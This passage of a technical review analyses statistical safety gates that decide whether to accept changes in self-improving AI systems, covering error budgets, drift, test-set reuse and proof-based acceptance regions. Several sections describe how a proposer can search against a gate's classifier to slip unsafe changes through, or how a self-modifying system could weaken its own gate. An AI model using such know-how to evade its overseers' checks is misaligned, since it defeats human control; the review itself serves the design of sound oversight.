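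The number of tests required depends far more on the size of the gain than on the attempt number. For a gain of one percentage point, the formula requires 236,000 tests at the first attempt. Comparing the two systems case by case can reduce this number considerably. Sun and colleagues show that the smallest gain their test reliably detects on pass/fail cases is about √(2d ln(2/α)/n), where n is the number of cases and d is the share of cases on which the two systems get different results. If the systems differ on 5% of cases, a one-point gain becomes detectable at around 4,400 tests, and about 9,000 tests give a 90% chance of acceptance.

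### What the gate achieved in experiments

Wu and colleagues first tried their gate on a problem small enough that they knew the true gain from every change. A program integrates 36 functions numerically, and each proposal changes how finely it divides the interval. They ran 2,000 trajectories of 40 rounds each. A simple screening rule kept any change that did better on eight sampled cases. In 76.5% of trajectories, it kept at least one change that made the program worse.

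The full gate made no false acceptances in any observed trajectory, which puts the true rate below about 0.2% of trajectories. The program's final success rate was 77.7% with the full gate and 75.8% with screening alone, and the full gate used 8.9 times as many evaluations.

The risk budget for the whole run contributed little to this result. A gate that tested every change at the 5% level, without a shared budget, also made no false acceptances and reached the same success rate with about 8% fewer evaluations. When Wu and colleagues required more accurate integrals, even the screening rule made no errors, and the full gate more than tripled the computation for the same final performance.

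In simulations with noisier results, the budget did reduce the share of trajectories with a false acceptance, from 3.4–4.0% to at most 0.2%. But nearly all the false acceptances it prevented were of changes with no effect, and it also rejected useful changes. Where no gain exceeded 0.10, the gate accepted 0.3 improvements per trajectory, compared with 1.3 for tests at a constant 5%. The gate could use only 512 tests per change, while the formula requires about 3,700 by attempt 10 for a gain of 0.10.

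Their demonstration on a real learning system had only two attempts. They trained an image classifier on ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes. In each attempt, they continued its training at three learning rates and picked the version that did best on development images. The gate then compared that version with the current classifier on 25,000 random draws from a separate pool of images.

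On the first attempt, only the candidate was right on 3,941 draws and only the current classifier on 954, a gain of 11.9 percentage points, so the gate accepted the candidate. The second candidate, trained from the accepted one, had scored 0.4 points higher on the development images. On the gate's draws, only the second candidate was right on 401 and only the current classifier on 405, so the gate kept the current classifier.

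On another set of images, the first change raised accuracy from 65.36% to 77.35%, and the rejected candidate scored 77.39%. Running the classifiers for each test took about 32 seconds, while all the training took four hours. The procedure worked from proposal to decision, but two attempts are too few to show how often it would make mistakes over a long series of attempts.

Testing makes more difference where real improvements are rare. ZayxShawn let small language models revise their own prompts when no large improvement was available. A greedy rule, which keeps every change that raises the measured score, accepted 13 to 21 changes per run, and 72–100% of these acceptances were false. The e-value gate accepted almost none. It uses α = 0.05 for each candidate, so its guarantee covers one decision at a time. Over a run with 100 useless candidates, it could still accept five on average.

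*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) describes a programming agent whose gate combines such tests with an error budget. With the agent's full set of methods, one strong language model solved five more of 52 tasks and another solved four more, in single runs.

### Limiting the share of bad acceptances

TRUST, the gate by Gao and colleagues, uses a weaker criterion. It limits the expected share of accepted changes that are bad, where a bad change is one that lowers the average score by at least a chosen tolerance. The gate starts with a budget q, and each test at level α subtracts α/(R + 1) from that budget, where R is the number of changes accepted so far.

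A bad change that the gate accepts after R others makes up at most 1/(R + 1) of all changes accepted by the end of the run. Its chance of passing is at most α, so it adds at most α/(R + 1) to the expected share of accepted changes that are bad. These amounts never total more than q, so the expected share is also at most q. The proof also assumes that the gate's correction for reused validation examples is large enough.

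Each acceptance therefore makes later tests easier to pass. With q = 0.30 and the error budget divided equally over 30 rounds, the gate tests at level 0.01 before its first acceptance and at 0.05 after four. The schedule 0.05/(k(k+1)) would fall to about 0.00005 by attempt 30. TRUST lets a language model decide which proposals get more of the error budget, and the guarantee holds even if that model chooses badly.

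The tolerance also reduces the number of tests needed, because the gate only has to show that a change loses less than the tolerated amount. With a tolerance of 0.10, a true gain of 0.05 is 0.15 above the level the gate has to rule out, compared with 0.05 without a tolerance. The number of tests needed is inversely proportional to the square of this distance, so the gate needs about a ninth as many.

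Gao and colleagues compared several gates on two question-answering benchmarks and one programming benchmark, using two language models and 200 validation examples. On average, 45.59% of the changes that the greedy rule accepted brought no improvement, compared with 2.78% of those that TRUST accepted with q = 0.30 and a tolerance of 0.10. Two gates based on Wu and colleagues' method accepted only three changes in total across all runs.

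Those two gates had far too few examples for such a strict criterion. With 200 tests and the schedule 0.05/(k(k+1)), Hoeffding's inequality requires a measured gain of more than 19 percentage points on the first attempt and 28 on the tenth.

The differences in final performance were smaller. Averaged over the six combinations of benchmark and model, scores rose by 24.8 points with TRUST, 23.6 with the greedy rule and 22.4 with ZayxShawn's gate. ZayxShawn's gate had an even lower share of bad acceptances than TRUST, about 1.1%. TRUST's main advantage over the greedy rule was that its scores were steadier. Its largest drop from an earlier score averaged 0.05 points, compared with 5 for the greedy rule.

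### Small losses that add up

If each new version is allowed to be slightly worse than the last, small losses can add up even when every test gives the right answer. Drug researchers call this bio-creep. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) studies it in diagnostic software that the manufacturer keeps updating. The paper's 2021 journal version is the forerunner that Wu and colleagues cite.

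In one simulation, the proposed models alternated between losing 2.5 percentage points of sensitivity (the share of sick patients classified correctly) while gaining 1.25 points of specificity (the share of healthy patients classified correctly), and the reverse. One policy compared each proposal only with the latest approved version and tolerated losses of up to 5 points. It approved about nine updates, and both measures fell from 0.79 to 0.72. Two other policies required each proposal to pass a comparison with every version approved so far, and both measures stayed at about 0.78.

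One of the successful policies limits the expected number of bad approvals, and the other limits their ratio to proven improvements. Both count only a recent window of time, because a fixed budget for an endless period leaves less and less for new tests. Feng and colleagues suggest that experts could do a full review every couple of years, with an automatic policy handling the updates in between. A follow-up paper, *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020), adds that such testing procedures control the error rate only if the data distribution stays the same throughout.

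TRUST compares each change with the current version, so its guarantee does not limit the total loss from a series of accepted changes (bio-creep). Ten accepted changes could each lose 9 points and all count as acceptable, although with 200 tests the gate would rarely accept such a change.

A rising average can also hide a loss on one kind of task. In *TAME*, Hamm and Zhang (2026) had a language model edit its prompt for a mixture of reasoning tasks. In 13 of 30 runs with a gate that checked only the average, performance on one task category collapsed at some point while the average rose. The loss was no longer visible by the end of each run. No category collapsed in 30 runs when the gate also compared each category with its starting level or its best level so far.

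Hamm and Zhang prove that these fixed comparisons limit the total loss in each category, however many changes the gate accepts. Comparing each change with the current version limits only the loss from that change. A designer could make refusing harmful requests one of the categories, so that better arithmetic could not compensate for worse refusals.

### The rising cost of smaller gains

Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, study agents that rewrite their own harness, meaning the prompts, code and tools around a fixed language model. Their first rule requires the gain on tasks that the agent used to fail to outweigh the largest loss that the rule allows on tasks it used to solve. Let J be the agent's current average score, Z its failure rate, D the permitted average change on solved tasks and ε an allowance for evaluation error. The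 rule can approve further improvements only while

J < 1 − (1 − Z) · D − ε

Suppose the agent either solves or fails each task, so that J = 1 − Z. With D = 0.05 and ε = 0.02, the rule approves no further changes once the agent solves 93.3% of tasks, because fixing the remaining failures would gain too little to offset the assumed loss. A second rule instead subtracts the losses measured for each candidate, so it can approve some improvements beyond this ceiling.

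Small gains still take many runs to verify under any rule. Let u = 1 − J be the distance from a perfect score. Cai and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any reliable procedure needs at least Z/(10u) runs of the candidate on average. For Z = 0.2 and u = 0.001 that is only 20 runs, but the minimum doubles each time u halves. For their second rule, they construct a case in which the number of tasks and the number of runs on each task need only be of order 1/u², up to logarithmic factors. The total number of runs is then of order 1/u⁴, which grows about sixteenfold each time u halves.

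In their experiment on data-science programming tasks, validation became the bottleneck long before the agent approached a perfect score. They generated 288 outputs using three methods. The original validation, with 48 tasks in each setting, approved two of these outputs. In later, more thorough tests, 26% to 39% of the outputs from each method appeared to meet the target for improvement.

### Harms too rare to affect an average

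When scores range from 0 to 1, a harm that occurs once in a million uses lowers the average score by at most one millionth. An improvement of a tenth of a percentage point elsewhere is at least a thousand times larger. Wu and colleagues state that their guarantee does not bound rare catastrophic losses.

A gate meant to exclude such a harm has to test for it directly. As with certifying a learned gate's threshold, ruling out a harm rate above p at error level α takes about ln(1/α)/p tests with no harm observed. For a rate of one in a million, that is 3 million tests at the 5% level. If the error level for attempt k is 0.05/(k(k+1)), the number of tests grows only logarithmically with k, from 3.7 million at attempt 1 to 17 million at attempt 1,000 and 31 million at attempt one million.

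Harms that require several steps can take fewer tests to rule out. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) analyses tests that start an agent from prepared states at successive milestones of a dangerous task. Suppose the agent must pass three milestones in one unbroken run to cause the harm. If it fails all 100 tests at each milestone, the paper's formula gives 95% confidence that a full run succeeds at most once in a million times. Reaching the same bound by testing only full runs would take 3 million tests instead of 300.

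The calculation assumes that no other route leads to the harm and that the agent is never more likely to pass a milestone in use than in the tests. If the agent can keep trying, the designer needs more tests, especially if the agent keeps its progress after a failed attempt. A harm that takes only one step, such as a destructive command, has no milestones to test separately, so the designer still needs millions of tests.

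## Checking that training examples still resemble the proposals

Every label count so far assumes that the training examples are independent draws from the distribution that future proposals will follow. A self-improving system undermines this assumption in ordinary use, because each mutation the gate accepts changes the system that makes the next proposal.

### Drift

Suppose the scores of unsafe mutations follow a bell curve, and the gate's threshold lets through one unsafe mutation in a million. If later unsafe mutations score half a standard deviation higher on average, the same threshold lets through about ten in a million. The same shift would raise a rate of 1% to only 3.4%. Drift therefore increases the error rate by the largest factor at the very low rates that a risk schedule requires late in a run.

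The obvious repair is to discard old labels, but that leaves fewer of them. Suppose the gate gains k unsafe labels per step, and the distribution of unsafe mutations changes by at most v per step, measured in total variation distance. If a gate that the designer fixed in advance accepts none of the unsafe examples from the last W steps, its average false acceptance rate over those steps is at most 3/(kW), with 95% confidence. The current rate may be higher by about vW/2, so

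δ ≤ 3/(kW) + vW/2

The best window is W = √(6/(kv)), which gives a bound of √(6v/k). With 1,000 unsafe labels per step and v at one in a million, the best window is 77 steps, and the designer can't certify a rate below about one in 13,000. The schedule 1/t² requires a rate below this bound from step 114 onwards. After step 1,000 the required rate is below v, so no number of labels from earlier steps is enough.

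Drift does not necessarily help a gate escape the impossibility theorem, which Scrivens extends to changing distributions in Proposition C.2. The inequality TPRₜ ≤ C · δₜ^β involves only the two distributions at step t, so the same constant C works for the whole run if their divergence of order α never exceeds a fixed limit.

With the corrected condition given earlier, p > α/(α − 1), the proposition covers the same power-law schedules as Theorem 1, so the "coverage gap" that Scrivens describes between the two results disappears. Scrivens also writes that this gap narrows as α approaches 1, but the required p then grows without limit.

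Scrivens states the proposition for every summable schedule, which is too broad. The proof bounds the sum of δₜ^β over N steps by N^(1−β) · B^β, where B is the total risk. This bound grows with N, so it can't show that the infinite sum is finite. The schedule c/(t ln² t) meets both dual conditions for two equal bell curves that never change, which are a special case of the proposition.

Scrivens argues that a gate which keeps learning can't escape the trade-off either, because learning only moves it to a different point on each step's trade-off curve. This is right for a single step, but over a run the gate's decisions also determine which system makes the next proposal, and therefore the next curve.

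### A proposer that searches for acceptances

A proposer may generate many mutations, score them with the gate's classifier and submit only the best one. Suppose half of all mutations are safe, and the gate accepts 10% of those. Suppose also that one mutation in 1,000 is an unsafe one that the classifier mistakenly scores above all the others. The gate accepts these mutations but rejects all other unsafe ones, so its false acceptance rate on randomly chosen examples is only 0.2%.

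| Mutations per submission | Chance of accepting an unsafe one | Chance of accepting a safe one | Unsafe share of acceptances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 5% | 2% |
| 10 | 1% | 40% | 2.4% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 90% | 9.6% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 37% | 63% |

With 100 mutations per submission, the gate accepts at least 94% of the unsafe mutations it receives, although its acceptance rate for random unsafe examples is still 0.2%.

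The harm comes from the classifier's errors. If the score were the exact likelihood ratio, the highest-scoring mutation in a mixed batch would also be the most likely to be safe, so selection would help. But even an exact score gives no protection when the whole batch consists of variants of one unsafe idea. If each variant independently has a 1% chance of passing, at least one of 100 will pass 63% of the time.

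One fix is to divide the target by the batch size. For a target of 1% and batches of 100, the designer must certify 0.01%, which takes about 30,000 unsafe examples instead of 299. The stricter threshold also rejects more safe mutations. Alternatively, the designer can let the proposer search as usual and label what it submits. This takes only 299 unsafe submissions, but each one requires a whole batch of mutations, and the certificate no longer holds if the gate or the proposer's search method changes.

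### Between independent draws and worst-case sequences

A proposer that picks the best of n mutations can make any kind of mutation at most n times as common as it was before selection. *Smoothed Analysis with Adaptive Adversaries* (Haghtalab, Roughgarden and Shetty, 2021) studies adversaries with this kind of limit. At each step, the adversary sees everything that has happened so far and chooses a distribution for the next case. The distribution is σ-smooth if it gives every set of cases at most 1/σ times the probability that a fixed base distribution gives it. The paper uses a uniform base distribution. At σ = 1 the cases are independent draws from the base distribution, and as σ approaches zero the adversary can choose almost anything. Best-of-n selection corresponds to σ = 1/n, with the distribution of mutations before selection as the base.

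Their proof shows that N cases from a smooth adversary lie, with high probability, within a set of roughly N/σ independent draws from the base distribution. If few of those draws fall into the region where a classifier errs, then few of the adversary's cases can fall there. Best-of-n selection is a simple example, because every submitted mutation is one of the nN that the proposer generated.

The resulting guarantees limit regret, which is how many more mistakes the learner makes than the best single classifier in its family. They apply when the learner receives the correct label after every step. The table gives the limits for d = 14, a million steps and σ = 0.01, omitting constants and all logarithmic factors except ln(1/σ).

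| How proposals arise | Order of the regret | Over a million steps |
|---|---|---|
| Independent draws | √(dN) | 3,700 |
| Smooth adversary, known base distribution | √(dN · ln(1/σ)) | 8,000 |
| Smooth adversary, unknown base distribution | d · √(N/σ) | 140,000 |
| Any sequence | √(LN), where L is the Littlestone dimension | no useful limit if L is infinite |

*Oracle-Efficient and Parameter-Free Agnostic Smoothed Online Learning* (Voitovych, Block and colleagues, 2026) gives the limit for an unknown base distribution. Its learner retrains once per step and gives each past example a small random weight, so that a single changed label is less likely to change its predictions abruptly. It doesn't require σ or the length of the run as inputs. If the proposer adds random noise to the parameters, the designer knows the base distribution and could aim for the smaller limit.

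None of these limits makes a risk budget achievable. Regret of order √N still grows without bound, and it doesn't count the mistakes that the best classifier makes. Smoothness is more useful for adjusting a certificate. If a gate accepts an unsafe mutation with probability r under the base distribution, it does so with probability at most r/σ against a smooth adversary. In the example with batches of 100, this bound is 10%, close to the actual 9.5%.

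The Littlestone dimension is the depth of the deepest Littlestone tree for the family, so it is infinite for cuts on a continuous feature. An adversary can make the gate wrong at every step by following such a tree, always presenting the midpoint of the range where the cut could still be.

A cutoff stored as a 32-bit number has a Littlestone dimension of 32, so a gate that halves the remaining range at each mistake makes at most 32 mistakes, however long it runs. All 32 could be unsafe acceptances. The zero-error cutoff gate, which accepts only readings up to the largest known safe one, would never accept an unsafe mutation, but an adversary could make it reject up to four billion safe ones by raising the reading a little each time. Random noise doesn't behave like this adversary, but a capable model trained against the gate's decisions might behave much like it.

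### Proposals that improve after a rejection

A proposer that responds to the gate may revise a rejected mutation into a safer one, so its response isn't always a threat. *PAC Learning with Improvements* (Attias, Blum and colleagues, 2025) studies a model in which each rejected case moves to an accepted point if one is within reach, and its true label changes accordingly.

Suppose mutations are safe when their reading is at most 0.50, readings are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a revision can change a reading by up to 0.05. If the gate's cutoff is 0.49, it at first rejects the safe mutations between 0.49 and 0.50, but the proposer can revise all of them until they pass, so the final error is zero. If the cutoff is 0.51, the gate accepts the unsafe mutations between 0.50 and 0.51. Mutations between 0.51 and 0.56 can also move into that range, so the error may reach 6% of proposals, compared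 with 1% without revisions.

This asymmetry favours conservative rules such as the zero-error cutoff gate. That gate stops making errors of either kind as soon as one safe example lies within 0.05 of the true cutoff, which is 95% likely with 59 labels. Without revisions, no finite number of labels guarantees zero error.

Attias and colleagues also prove that a finite VC dimension is neither necessary nor sufficient for learning in their model. If every mutation can turn into any other, one known safe example is enough to learn any family, because the gate can accept only that mutation and the proposer can always produce it.

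Learning can fail even when the VC dimension is finite. Suppose the safe readings fill the middle half of the range, except for one unsafe point at a random place in it. Mutations outside the middle half can move anywhere, while those inside can't move. The training data almost surely miss the unsafe point. If the gate accepts much of the middle half, it will probably accept that point too, and under the worst-case assumption all the outside mutations then move there. If the gate accepts little of the middle half, it rejects many safe mutations that can't move. The expected error is therefore at least 25%, however many labels the learner has.

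Families in which the overlap of two safe regions is also a safe region avoid this problem, and they are the same families in which the zero-error rule learns quickly. In experiments on three real data sets and one artificial one, risk-averse classifiers sometimes began with more errors, but the errors fell sharply as rejected cases improved. These benefits depend on revisions that change the mutation's actual safety. If a proposer changes only the features the gate uses, the problem of the exploited classifier returns.

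### Reusing the same test examples

Held-out examples can stop being representative even if the proposals never change. Suppose a designer has 1,000 gates that guess at random, and scores them all on the same 1,000 labelled examples, half of them safe. The designer reverses every gate that scores below 50% and then takes a majority vote of all 1,000. The vote is right about 79% of the time on those examples but only half the time on new ones, because each score gave the designer a little information about the labels and the vote combined it.

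*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes how to limit this leak. If the designer learns only yes-or-no answers from the held-out set, j answers can form at most 2^j sequences. Given one sequence, the next candidate doesn't otherwise depend on the held-out examples, so an ordinary test of it is valid. The designer can therefore cover every sequence by dividing the allowed chance of failure by 2^j.

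Suppose the designer tests 100 gates in turn, and certifies that a gate accepts at most 1% of unsafe proposals only if it accepts none of the held-out unsafe examples. Reusing one set of about 7,200 unsafe examples is enough for 95% confidence across the whole series. Using a fresh set for each gate would take about 76,000 examples in total.

Sun and colleagues further reduce the penalty for reusing the test set by counting only decision histories with the observed number of acceptances. If the gate accepted five of the first 99 changes, there are about 72 million such histories, compared with 2⁹⁹ possible histories. In that case, at round 100 with one candidate per round, the smallest gain their test reliably detects is about 1.6 times as large as with a fresh set of the same size. The method requires that the proposer see only the decisions, not the scores.

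Dwork and colleagues also propose Thresholdout, which compares each result on the training data with the corresponding result on the held-out data. If the two are close, it only confirms that they are close. If they differ, it returns a value with added random noise. The number of questions it can answer grows exponentially with the size n of the held-out set, as long as overfitting occurs at most about n² times.

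A method needs randomness to answer many questions about averages, even approximately, when each question may depend on earlier answers. Cohen, Kaplan and colleagues prove in *Is Randomness Necessary for Adaptive Data Analysis?* (2026) that an analyst with unlimited computing power can make any deterministic method fail after roughly n questions, ignoring logarithmic factors. Efficient randomized methods can answer about n² questions.

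TRUST, the gate by Gao and colleagues, corrects for reuse inside its betting test. The gate rescales each score difference from the range −1 to 1 to the range 0 to 1. With a tolerated loss ε, a change is unacceptable if its average rescaled difference is at most (1 − ε)/2. TRUST raises this boundary to

(1 − ε)/2 + ζ · b

where ζ is the probability that the next test example is one the gate has used before, and b is the strength of the correction. With ε = 0.10, b = 0.02 and every example already used, the boundary rises from 0.45 to 0.47. The candidate then has to show that it loses less than 6 points instead of 10.

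The guarantee holds only if reuse never raises the average rescaled difference of an unacceptable change by more than b, which the designer has to assume. In the voting example, b would have to be about 0.14. Setting b to its largest permitted value, (1 + ε)/2, covers any possible bias, but the boundary then reaches 1 once every example has been used before, and the gate can't accept anything.

### Labels only for accepted mutations

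If the designer learns whether a mutation is safe only by adopting it, the designer never learns which of the gate's rejections were wrong. Learning theorists call this apple tasting, because one has to bite an apple to know whether it is rotten. *Apple Tasting* (Raman, Subedi and colleagues, 2023) traces the model to Helmbold and colleagues (2000).

Suppose exactly one reading out of infinitely many is safe. A gate that rejects everything never finds it, so let the gate accept each proposal with probability q until it does. Over N steps, it accepts at most qN unsafe mutations on average, and it rejects about 1/q safe ones before the first success. Setting q to 1/√N makes these two numbers equal. For a million steps, that means up to 1,000 mistakes of each kind on average.

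A risk budget makes such exploration almost impossible. To keep the expected number of unsafe acceptances at 0.05 over a million steps, q has to be one in 20 million. The gate would then reject about 20 million safe mutations before accepting one, but the run has only a million steps.

If exactly one reading is unsafe instead, the gate can accept everything until its first mistake and avoid that reading afterwards. Raman and colleagues prove that when some classifier in the family is perfect, the smallest achievable number of mistakes is constant, of order √N or of order N, depending on the family. It is of order N for cuts on a continuous feature, because the adversary can use the midpoint strategy. They count both kinds of mistake equally, so even a constant number may be too many for a safety gate.

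A learner can make far fewer mistakes if it chooses the order of the cases. In *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami, 2026), the learner picks the next case from a fixed batch. With a cut, it can start with the lowest reading, move upwards and stop accepting after the first unsafe mutation, so it makes at most one mistake. In the paper's model, if the VC dimension is finite, the number of mistakes on a batch of n cases grows more slowly than n. Depending on the family, it may be constant, grow no faster than ln n or grow roughly as √n. If the VC dimension is infinite, the number grows in proportion to n.

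The more reliable fix is to have the oracle label some mutations without adopting them, including some that the gate rejects. Labelling only the mutations that the gate would accept, as in the less demanding certificate described earlier, is enough to check δ but doesn't show which safe mutations the gate rejects.

### A learner that changes itself

A system that can modify its own learning procedure may also enlarge the family of classifiers it chooses from. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) gives the example of a classifier that uses the powers of one feature up to some degree. Raising the degree never worsens the fit to the training data, so a system that rewards fit may keep raising it. Each increase raises the VC dimension, and with it the number of labels needed.

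Their first theorem considers the union of all the families the system could reach under its own rule for accepting changes. Guarantees that hold for every distribution are preserved if and only if this union has a finite VC dimension. Limiting the VC dimension of each family isn't enough, because a family with only one classifier has a VC dimension of zero, but the union of all such families contains every possible classifier. Changing the optimiser or the learning rate doesn't change the family, but adding layers or features may enlarge it.

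The gate they propose has two parts. The new family must lie within a reference family of VC dimension at most K, which the designer fixes before seeing the validation data. The error on n validation examples must also fall by at least 2ε + τ, where τ is the required real improvement and ε is of order

√((K + ln(1/η)) / n)

With probability at least 1 − η, the measured error of every classifier in the reference family is within ε of its true error. When this holds, every accepted change lowers the true error by at least τ. The system can reuse the same validation examples for any number of changes, because the bound covers every classifier it could choose.

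The drawback is a large margin. With K = 14, η = 0.05 and 100,000 validation examples, 2ε is about 2.6 percentage points, ignoring constants. The gate will usually reject a real improvement smaller than that. The number of accepted changes is also limited, since the error can't fall below zero. If the error starts at 30% and τ is one percentage point, the gate can accept at most 30 changes.

The proof assumes independent examples from one fixed distribution, so it doesn't address drift. It also requires that the system never weaken the gate. Wang and colleagues suggest making the gate immutable, enforcing it from outside, or applying the same test to every change to the gate. They acknowledge that the last option leads to a regress they don't fully resolve. A follow-up paper, *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2026), applies the bounded-capacity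 condition to whether people can still correct a system after it has modified itself.

### A harm bound without independent data

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) replaces the single classifier with a collection of theories about how observations and harms arise. Each theory has a prior probability, which Bayes' theorem updates as data arrive. The gate rejects an action if a sufficiently plausible theory predicts too high a probability of harm.

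A proof for independent data shows that the most cautious plausible theory, the one with the highest product of posterior probability and predicted harm, never underestimates the true harm once there are enough observations. The proof doesn't establish how many are enough.

Another version allows any dependence between observations, including drift and a proposer that responds to the gate, provided that one of the theories describes the whole process correctly. The gate ranks the theories by posterior probability and keeps each theory whose posterior probability is at least a fraction ρ of the total for that theory and all those ranked above it. If ρ is below η times the prior probability of the true theory, the gate keeps the true theory at every step with probability at least 1 − η. Whenever the gate keeps the true theory, the highest harm probability among the theories it keeps is an upper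 bound on the true harm probability.

The proof resembles the argument for the betting test. When the true theory generates the data, one divided by its posterior probability never rises on average. The chance that this quantity ever grows by a factor of 1/η is at most η. So with probability at least 1 − η, the true theory's posterior probability never falls below η times its prior, which is high enough for the gate to keep the theory.

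This bound suits a risk schedule because it holds at all steps at once. If the gate rejects every mutation whose predicted harm exceeds a limit cₜ, the chance of any harm over the run is at most η plus the sum of the cₜ. With η = 0.025 and limits that add up to 0.025, that chance is at most 0.05. The guarantee requires no minimum number of labels, but with little data the gate may reject nearly everything.

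Bengio and colleagues tested the idea on a small game with 10 possible actions and at most 25 rounds. An action that earned too high a reward caused an explosion, which ended the game. The hidden parameters had 1,024 possible settings, all equally likely at first. With η = 0.05, the guarantee requires a ρ below about 0.00005, so a theory with a probability of one in 20,000 can be enough to block an action. When ρ was very small, the gate rejected almost every action, and both explosions and rewards were rare. When ρ was close to 1, it rejected few actions and explosions were frequent.

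The guarantee fails if the true theory isn't in the collection. An infinite collection must also be countable, so that each theory can have a prior probability above zero. Calculating the probabilities exactly would be impossible for a realistic system, so Bengio and colleagues expect to estimate them with a neural network. They list as an open problem how to stop the agent that proposes actions from learning to exploit errors in that estimate.

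## Comparing a learned gate with a proof-based gate

Scrivens proposes an alternative to the trained classifier that uses no labelled mutations. It starts from one system that the oracle has found safe and accepts any system close enough to it. If a proof establishes a distance within which every system is safe, the false acceptance rate is zero at every step, and the designer needs no more labels as the run gets longer.

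### The Lipschitz ball

Let θ₀ be the parameters of a robot controller that the oracle has run on a fixed list of scenarios, each with a start and a target. The safety margin is the shortest distance between the robot and any obstacle at any moment of these runs. The gate also needs a Lipschitz constant L, which limits how fast behaviour changes with the parameters. (Earlier, L was the likelihood ratio.) If a mutated controller θ lies at distance ‖θ − θ₀‖ from the original, then at every moment its robot is at most L · ‖θ − θ₀‖ away from where the original's robot would be. The gate in Scrivens accepts θ when

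‖θ − θ₀‖ < r, where r = margin / L

The accepted controllers form a ball of radius r around θ₀. The proof that they are all safe uses only the triangle inequality. The original robot stays at least one margin away from every obstacle, so for the mutated robot

distance to any obstacle ≥ margin − L · ‖θ − θ₀‖ > 0

This holds for the listed scenarios, as the oracle simulates them. A new start and target could still lead to a collision.

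How often a random mutation falls inside the ball depends on its size. Suppose a mutation adds independent noise with standard deviation σ to each of n parameters. Its squared distance from θ₀ is then σ² times a chi-squared variable with n degrees of freedom, so

P(inside) = P(χ²ₙ < r²/σ²)

A chi-squared variable with n degrees of freedom has mean n and, when n is large, is usually relatively close to it. Nearly all mutations therefore lie at a distance of about σ√n, and about half fall inside the ball when σ = r/√n. Scrivens treats P(inside) as the true positive rate. But since everything in the ball is safe, the true positive rate is P(inside)/P(safe), which is at least as high as P(inside).

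### Whether the ball is a different kind of gate

Proposition 4 in Scrivens presents the ball as different in kind from a classifier. It states that, under absolute continuity, any classifier with δ = 0 has a TPR of zero, while some verification gate has δ = 0 and a positive TPR.

The proof of the first claim uses no facts about training or statistics, so it applies to any acceptance region, including the ball. It shows that, under absolute continuity, a region that contains unsafe mutations with probability zero also contains safe ones with probability zero. The ball contains safe mutations with positive probability and no unsafe ones, so absolute continuity fails in the parameter space where the ball is defined. The two claims therefore can't both hold for gates that take the same input.

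The ball even fits Scrivens's definition of a classification gate, which reduces the parameters to a few features and applies a yes-or-no rule to them. Its single feature is the distance from θ₀, and its rule is a cutoff. Scrivens argues that the comparison is fair because both gates receive mutations from the same distribution, but a gate that takes 13 summary numbers as input can't compute the distance from θ₀.

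The advantage therefore comes from reading the full parameters and knowing L. A designer who could measure the distance but didn't know L could still set a cutoff from labelled examples, and m clean tests on unsafe mutations would certify a false acceptance rate of about 3/m. With L, a single measured margin covers every controller in the ball, including untested ones. This guarantee doesn't depend on how the controllers are proposed, so it isn't weakened by drift or by a proposer that searches for acceptances.

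### Eighteen classifiers and one ball

The companion paper reports that eighteen classifier configurations failed the dual conditions on the simulated robot, while the ball accepted all 500 mutations without a false acceptance. Scrivens ran three of the eighteen for 500 steps: the gate trained once on 200 examples, the retrained gate, and one that combines a hand-built safety rule with a learned boundary. The combined gate's false acceptance rates added up to 45.2, and it accepted only 5% of safe mutations.

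The other fifteen each had 1,000 labelled examples. They include logistic regression, random forests and a deep network, and use the 13 features, the 240 raw parameters or both. Each one's false acceptance rates added up to between 49 and 89. Despite its perfect training accuracy, the deep network given the raw parameters accepted safe mutations only about 1.3 times as often as unsafe ones. Its TPR summed to 66 and its δ to 52.

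For the raw parameters, 1,000 examples are very few. Logistic regression classified 71.8% of them correctly, but a flat boundary fitted by least squares in 240 dimensions would get about 71% right even if a fair coin toss decided every label. The 71.8% score is therefore no evidence that the classifier had learned anything. More labels might have helped considerably.

A much better classifier would also have failed the test, because all fifteen gates have fixed thresholds, like those in the synthetic runs. At Δ = 2, the best synthetic gate had almost exactly the highest possible TPR for its δ. More training could barely have improved it, but it needed a stricter threshold. At δ = 0.0001, the total risk over 500 steps is 0.05, and the best possible gate still accepts 4.3% of safe points.

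The theory paper contains a fairer test, in which Scrivens varied the permitted δ. Across 72 combinations of classifier, separation and δ, the trained gates reached 52% to 94% of the ceiling from Hölder's inequality.

For each synthetic separation, the companion paper lists a "ball utility" of 500. No ball could achieve this on those data, because the bell curves put unsafe points in every region and a gate with δ = 0 would have to reject everything. The figure presumably comes from the robot run.

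### The size of the mutations

The robot run used much smaller mutations than the classifier tests. The classifier tests used noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 per parameter, while Scrivens tested the ball with noise of 0.00033. The ball's radius was 0.00731, which is the margin of 0.326 divided by the L of 44.57.

| | Noise 0.00033 | Noise 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Typical distance from θ₀ | 0.0051 | 0.155 |
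| Distance relative to the ball's radius | 0.7 | 21 |
| Chance of falling inside | almost 1 | about 10⁻²⁶⁸ |

When Scrivens tested a ball gate on the larger mutations, it accepted none in 200 steps. Two other gates, which ran the full oracle on every proposal, made no false acceptances on these mutations, and their true positive rates added up to 37 and 78. These gates were slow, but they accepted useful changes that the ball gate could not.

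At the smaller size, almost every mutation lies inside the ball. If the ball is sound, all 500 proposals were safe, so a gate that accepted everything would have achieved the same result.

The 500 changes must also have been separate variations on the same θ₀, because random steps of this size would have carried the controller out of the ball at about the third step if each had started from the last. Such a gate satisfies the dual conditions because it can accept small variations forever, but the system never moves further than r from its starting point. In a separate run, Scrivens searched for better controllers inside a ball by following an estimated performance gradient, and the score rose by 2.95%.

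### Estimating L from probes

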